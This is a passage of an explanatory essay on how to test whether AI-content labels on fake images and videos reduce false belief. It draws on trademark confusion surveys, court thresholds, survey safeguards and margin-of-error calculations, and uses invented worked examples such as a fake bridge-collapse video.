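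A similar circle could develop around AI labels. As labels spread, people may expect one on every fake and trust pictures that have none. More of them will then believe unlabelled fakes, and lawmakers may respond by demanding more labels. But unlike shoppers, who are right to assume that a shirt is licensed if courts ban all unlicensed shirts, people who assume that every fake has a label are wrong as long as platforms miss many of them.

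So far, the evidence for this implied authenticity effect is limited to the short term. Participants in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment saw only 12 posts, so the experiment can't show how years of seeing labels affect people.

If the effect does grow, it will distort the tests. Suppose that 30% of people currently believe an unlabelled fake and 22% believe a labelled one, so the label's measured effect is 8 points. After some years of labelling, 36% believe the unlabelled fake and 22% still believe the labelled one. The measured effect has risen to 14 points because people have become more trusting of unlabelled fakes, although the label protects them no better than before.

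Researchers can detect this by reporting belief in the unlabelled version separately each time they repeat a test with new fakes of similar quality. They could also ask a new random sample each year, "If a post has no AI label, what, if anything, does that tell you?" Asking in several countries would help, because labelling rules take effect at different times. If more people start answering "that it's real" soon after a country introduces labels, but not in countries without them, the labels are the likely cause.

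### How often surveys decide cases

All this effort may go into evidence that rarely matters. Barton Beebe's *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement* (2006) examined federal trial court opinions from a five-year period. Only 20% of the 331 opinions discussed survey evidence and only 10% credited it, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship. In the 843 cases that Brown and colleagues reviewed, judges discussed surveys in only 69, or about 8% (their article gives the figure as 12%). Swann found only 26 Eveready surveys and 7 Squirt surveys that had openly influenced the outcome in ten years of decisions up to 2012.

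Other figures make surveys seem much more important. Beebe and colleagues cite a study in which parties introduced surveys in 57.4% of infringement cases that reached final judgment. Bartholomew and colleagues cite another study, which found that in 91.7% of the opinions that credited a survey, the court ruled for the party that submitted it.

The figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Many opinions come from early stages of a case, before anyone has paid for a survey, so surveys are rarer among all opinions than among cases that reach final judgment. Judges may also discuss a survey without giving it weight. Diamond and Swann add that courts rely on surveys more than they admit, because they fear reversal on appeal if they rely openly on evidence that the other side's expert has criticised. None of these counts includes disputes that settled after one side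 saw the other's survey.

The 91.7% is also weaker evidence of influence than it seems, since a judge who already favours one side may find its survey more convincing. The data from Brown and colleagues have a similar problem. Plaintiffs who submitted surveys were more likely to win, and more than 30% of them won even when their other evidence was weak. But plaintiffs choose whether to submit a survey, and they are more likely to do so when the result helps their case.

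Judges seem to be paying more attention to surveys. In *Eveready Vs. Squirt*, Keyes and Martin-Shakya (2025) report that the number of trademark opinions discussing surveys has "surged" in the last five years in the Ninth Circuit, the largest in the country. They followed the two formats through requests for an early ban, challenges to the expert's evidence, requests for a decision without trial, and trials before a judge.

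In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit appeals court revived a lawsuit by the drinks company Monster Energy against 4monster, a Chinese maker of outdoor gear. Bloomberg Law's *Monster Revives Trademark Case Over ‘4monster’ at Ninth Circuit* (2025) reports that the lower court was wrong to judge for itself how credible Monster's survey evidence was. Monster now has a chance to put its survey before a jury, which may still reject it.

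A platform can ignore a study showing that its label doesn't work, whereas a judge has to deal with a survey that a party submits. The platform study is more likely to matter if a regulator or the platform has agreed beforehand what it will do if the label fails, such as changing the wording.

### Safeguards for a label test

Preregistration makes it harder to hide unwelcome results. Before collecting any data, researchers file their questions, coding rules, sample size and main comparison in a public registry that records the date. They can't then choose the most flattering of several analyses without readers noticing, and a registered test with no published result suggests that somebody shelved it. A platform could still run six private trials and register only the design that worked, so the registration should list every earlier test of the same label, including internal ones.

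Open materials let critics check whether a question was leading or a control unsuitable. For a label test, researchers should publish the posts as respondents saw them, the questionnaire, the anonymised answers and how each was coded. Beebe and colleagues could repeat Jay's survey because the experts behind the original surveys had explained their designs. The repeat showed how unstable the Pretzel Crisps figure was, which nobody could have learned from the 55% alone.

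Asking respondents how certain they are separates guesses from firm beliefs and takes only a few seconds. This question should follow the one about whether the event happened, and every group should answer it, including people who never saw the fake. Researchers should decide in advance whether "somewhat likely" counts as believing, and publish the full distribution of answers so that others can use a different cutoff.

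Coders who don't know which group each answer came from can't favour the label, even unconsciously. Courts expect trademark surveys to be double-blind, meaning that neither the interviewers nor the respondents know who is paying for the survey or why. An online survey has no interviewer, so a researcher's hopes can most easily affect the data during coding. If a coder could tell the group from an answer, a third person can blank out the revealing words before two coders read the answers separately. The researchers can then report how often the two coders agreed.

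Agreeing on the survey design beforehand can prevent a dispute between experts later. A platform and a consumer group, for example, could choose the fakes and the control posts together, and each could write down which result would change its mind. If they can't agree on how to word a question, they can ask each version of a random half of the respondents. This requires a larger sample, but it shows whether the wording affects the results. The two sides also need opposing interests, because a platform and its advertisers might agree on a test that any label would pass.

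Independent researchers should run any test of a platform's own label. A regulator could choose them and collect the money from the platform, which would see the results only when the public did. Outsiders can do part of the work without the platform's permission, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did in their audit. But only the platform can withhold a label from a random group of real users, so it would have to cooperate on that step while the researchers decided who was in the group and analysed the data.

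## Setting a threshold and reading the results

Even a careful, independent test ends in percentages, and someone has to decide whether they are good enough. In an invented example, researchers test an AI label on a fake video of a bridge collapse, with 300 people in each of three randomly assigned groups:

| What people saw | Believed the bridge had collapsed | Net confusion |
|---|---|---|
| A post without the false claim | 12% | – |
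| The fake without a label | 60% | 48 points |
| The fake with a label | 36% | 24 points |

The label prevented half of the fake's influence, which the platform could call a success. A critic could answer that more than a third of viewers still believe a bridge fell down. Both have read the table correctly, and they will disagree until they agree on a threshold for success.

### What courts accept

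American trademark courts have the same argument, and the Lanham Act doesn't set a number. According to Beebe and colleagues, courts generally require 20% to 30% of relevant buyers to be confused about source, affiliation or sponsorship before finding infringement. Beebe and colleagues also quote J. Thomas McCarthy, who advises in his leading treatise on American trademark law that any figure below 20% be checked carefully against the other evidence.

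Some courts have accepted lower figures. Written Description's *Likelihood of Confusion* (2019), a blog post about a panel discussion, reports trademark lawyer David Bernstein's view that the working threshold is around 15%. Courts often treat a result below that as a sign that confusion is unlikely. Beebe and colleagues still found 9% confusion after their T-shirt shoppers ticked a box, and they likewise describe that rate as below the level that typically leads to a finding against the seller.

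Similar percentages have led to very different outcomes:

| Dispute | Survey result | What the court made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Beefeater gin and a restaurant called Sign of the Beefeater (1976) | 15%, noise included | Not "small" |
| Exxon and Texon (1980) | About 15%, noise included | "A high possibility of confusion" |
| Two candy wrappers | 34% and 48% | Supported a ban before trial |
| KIND and Clif snack bars | 15% net | Little weight |
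| Jack Daniel's and Bad Spaniels (2018) | 29% net | Infringement |
| Jack Daniel's and Bad Spaniels (2025) | The same 29% | Little weight, no infringement |

The candy wrappers come from *Comments on Use of Survey Evidence in Trademark Litigation*, advice to a Russian court from the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell.

These numbers are conventions, and nobody seems to have derived them from the harm that confusion does. In the Beefeater case, the trial judge dismissed 15% as a small percentage. The appeals court disagreed because the case involved "the entire restaurant-going community", and added that the percentage required may vary from case to case.

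Bernstein pointed out that many of the leading 15% cases also date from before experts routinely used control groups, so the 15% included guesses and other noise. If half of that was noise, a modern survey of the same restaurant would find about 7% net confusion, which most courts would now consider too low. Written Description leaves open whether judges should accept lower figures today or discard the old ones.

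A judge who names a threshold may not be bound by it. In 2018 the trial judge in the Bad Spaniels case called a survey result of 29% "nearly double the threshold", as Keyes reports, so the judge evidently had about 15% in mind. Under the 20% to 30% standard, 29% would only fall within the range. The judge later discounted the survey because, according to Dorsey & Whitney, it might not have allowed for the toy being a parody. Fox Rothschild's *Ninth Circuit Rules That a Parodic Dog Toy Does Not Dilute* (2026) describes the August 2026 appeal ruling in which the whiskey company lost its remaining claim, for dilution.

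### No pass mark for AI labels

No regulator appears to have set a comparable figure for AI labels. The experts drafting the EU's code of practice did ask, in their first draft, for studies of how well citizens recognise AI content with and without labels, including experiments, surveys and eye tracking (European Commission, 2025). In the second draft, they hoped to "preferably test" the icons and explanatory text before releasing the final code (European Commission, 2026).

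The Commission tested the icons, but the findings reported in PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) include no minimum score that an icon had to reach.

The final code mainly sets rules for label design. It also requires testing before release, but according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, this requirement covers hidden marks and the software that detects them, not what viewers believe.

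Companies that don't sign the code may face something closer to an effectiveness test. The law firm Bird & Bird, whose analysis PPC Land summarises, says they would have to show that their own technical approach is at least as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as the code's. But this test compares two technical solutions without requiring either to prevent a given share of false beliefs.

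Companies can show compliance by following the code, so a broadcaster could probably meet its legal duty with a label like the one in the bridge test. The code's labelling section includes a measure on review, feedback and cooperation with authorities, and Bontcheva and colleagues could expand that measure in a later version to cover test results.

### Ceilings, reductions and harm

A regulator could adapt a threshold from trademark practice, though the options below are analogies and not existing rules on AI labels.

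The simplest threshold is a fixed ceiling, for example that a labelled fake may leave no more than 20% net confusion. A ceiling is easy to understand and emphasizes how many people are still deceived. It also limits the discretion of whoever judges the result. Even a slightly arbitrary number is better than an informal poll like the one Barton Beebe described at the panel where Bernstein spoke, in which a judge apparently wandered around the courthouse asking teenage girls whether "Miss Seventeen" girdles came from the magazine *Seventeen*.

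The bridge label would fail a 20% ceiling, since 24 points of false belief remain. But the result depends heavily on which fake the testers choose. An unconvincing fake that adds only 15 points of false belief would pass without any label, so a platform could pass by testing its label on fakes like that.

Question wording can matter as much as the choice of threshold. Smith, Gambrell & Russell describe an experiment in which 56% of people said the United States should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 39% said it should "forbid" them. That 17-point gap is larger than the difference between a 15% threshold and a 30% one. A control group removes only some of this error.

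A regulator could instead require a minimum reduction, such as preventing half of the fake's influence, which the bridge label would narrowly achieve. This standard measures the label's own effect, so testing it on an unconvincing fake no longer guarantees a pass. It is also close to the Second Circuit's requirement that a disclaimer significantly reduce confusion.

However, a large reduction in confusion can still leave many people confused. The fine print on the Notre Dame T-shirt page cut confusion by more than 60%, but 28% of people were still confused.

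Both rules treat all false beliefs as equally bad. A fake notice that a polling station has closed can cost people their votes, while a fake picture of a celebrity's haircut costs viewers almost nothing. Suppose that 100,000 people see each fake, both carry labels, and 24% net confusion remains. If 5% of those misled about the polling station stay at home, 1,200 people lose their vote:

100,000 × 0.24 × 0.05 = 1,200

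The fake about a haircut misleads as many people as the fake about voting, but it has no consequences. A regulator could reasonably set a lower limit on the percentage of people misled by fakes about voting than by fakes about haircuts, just as the Beefeater court allowed the percentage to vary.

Whoever ranks the harms may have political reasons for calling a topic dangerous. Justice Sotomayor worried that surveys about parodies would give rich brands "an effective veto over mockery". A government that could demand stricter tests for any subject it disliked would have a similar power over satire.

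The best rule would probably require a label both to prevent at least half of a fake's influence and to keep the remaining influence below a fixed ceiling. Before any testing, officials would publish a short list of topics with a lower ceiling, such as voting procedures and medical emergencies. A label could then not pass just because it was tested on clumsy fakes, or because it halved a very large influence. The bridge label would fail, because it meets the first condition but not the second.

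### How precise the figures are

The 24 points in the bridge test are an estimate, because a different 600 people would have given slightly different answers. For a difference between two groups, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who hold the false belief, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. The 1.96 is there because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its middle. For the labelled fake and the control group:

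1.96 × √[(0.36 × 0.64) ÷ 300 + (0.12 × 0.88) ÷ 300] = 0.066

The margin is 6.6 points, so the interval runs from about 17 to 31 points. If researchers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure.

This interval includes 20%, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A platform that has to show that less than 20% net confusion remains would fail, because the true figure could be as high as 31%, and a critic who has to show that more than 20% remains would also fail, because it could be as low as 17%. It is also unclear whether the disclosure meets the requirement to prevent half of the influence, because the interval for the share prevented runs from roughly 37% to 63%.

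More respondents would narrow the interval. If the true figure is 24 points, researchers need about 1,650 people per group for an 80% chance that the whole interval falls above 20. With 300 per group, the chance is only about 22%. Survey percentages used in court are also imprecise. If a survey of 200 people finds 15% confusion before subtracting noise, the interval is about 10% to 20%, which is too wide for a strict 15% rule to be meaningful.

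Smith, Gambrell & Russell note that a margin of error strictly applies only to samples drawn at random from a population, and that almost no trademark surveys use random samples. Random assignment still justifies using the formula for the difference between two groups, but the formula accounts only for chance variation. Using a different fake or a leading question could easily change the result by more than 6.6 points.

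### Real videos and missing labels

Suppose the researchers also showed people a real video of a flood, with the same label because someone had sharpened the picture with AI. Belief in the flood falls from 70% without the label to 62% with it. The label caused this 8-point error, though with 300 people per group the confidence interval runs from almost 0 to 16 points.

The label still improved discernment. Using the d′ formula, the score rises from 0.27 without labels to 0.66 with them, because belief in the fake fell much more than belief in the real video. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what people see under the label. For every 100 views, a label on the fake prevents 24 false beliefs, and a label on the real video makes 8 people reject something true. The label reduces mistakes overall if fakes account for more than a quarter of the views of labelled videos:

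8 ÷ (24 + 8) = 25%

If rejecting a real flood warning does three times as much harm as believing in a fake bridge collapse, fakes have to account for more than half.

Beebe said at the panel that courts should consider both the people a name confuses and the people who understand it. If a court bans a name because it confuses 15% of people, the other 85% lose a sign they had understood correctly. A platform should likewise publish the share of viewers who wrongly reject real videos next to the share who believe fakes.

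Unlabelled fakes also matter. Suppose that 65% of people believe the bridge video if it has no label but other posts in their feed do, compared with 60% when no posts have labels. If the platform labels 40% of fakes, average belief is:

(0.40 × 36%) + (0.60 × 65%) = 53.4%

53.4% − 12% = 41.4 points of net confusion

Without any labels, net confusion would be 48 points. The labels therefore prevent only 6.6 points, or about 14% of the fakes' influence, although the same label prevented half of it in the experiment. Most of this shortfall comes from fakes that carry no label. The extra trust people now place in unlabelled fakes adds only 3 points, since net confusion would be 38.4 points without it.

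The calculation assumes that labelled and unlabelled fakes get the same number of views and are equally convincing. With these figures, labelling fewer than about 17% of fakes would do more harm than good. Labelling every fake would still leave confusion at 24 points, so this platform would need to improve its label as well as label more fakes to meet a 20% ceiling.

### Checking a claim that a label "works" or "fails"

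A reader who comes across such a claim can ask:

1. **Which belief did the researchers measure?** A label can convince everyone that AI made a video and leave many of them believing in the event.
2. **What did the control group see?** An unlabelled version shows what the label changed. Measuring how much influence remains also takes people who never saw the false claim.
3. **What are the original percentages?** "Halved" can mean a fall from 48 points to 24 or from 4 to 2.
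4. **What did participants know beforehand?** In the Bad Spaniels case, the judge discounted the toy company's focus groups because the moderator had started by telling them the toy was a spoof, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona (2025).
5. **Did the researchers drop anyone after assigning the groups?** Leaving out people who missed the label usually makes it look better.
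6. **Did the test include true posts and unlabelled fakes?** If not, it can't show the label's side effects.
7. **How many real fakes get the label?** An experiment in which every fake has one overstates what viewers gain.
8. **Who chose the threshold, and when?** Anyone who chooses it after seeing the results can make the label pass or fail.
9. **If the finding is "no significant difference", how wide is the interval?** A wide interval means that the study couldn't tell.

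The last question helps researchers avoid a very common mistake, which is treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. In the invented test, belief in unlabelled fakes rose from 60% to 65% when other posts had labels. With 300 people per group, the confidence interval for that 5-point rise runs from about −3 to +13, so a researcher would report no significant difference. But the rise added 3 points to net confusion across the platform. If the rise is real, a study of this size has about a one in four chance of detecting it, and researchers would need about 1,470 people per group for an 80% chance.

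In the T-shirt experiment, for example, confusion was 8 points higher with the bold notice than with the fine print. But with fewer than 100 people per group in the analysis, the data are compatible with anything from about 6 points less confusion to 22 points more. Beebe and colleagues conclude that the bold notice has no advantage, but an experiment this small can't rule out a modest advantage.

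Keyes's conclusion that the new Bad Spaniels tag was "wholly ineffective" has the same weakness, because the interval around his result includes a 6-point drop in confusion.

A null result is much more informative when the interval is narrow, as in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment on policy messages, where the margin was only about 2 points either way.
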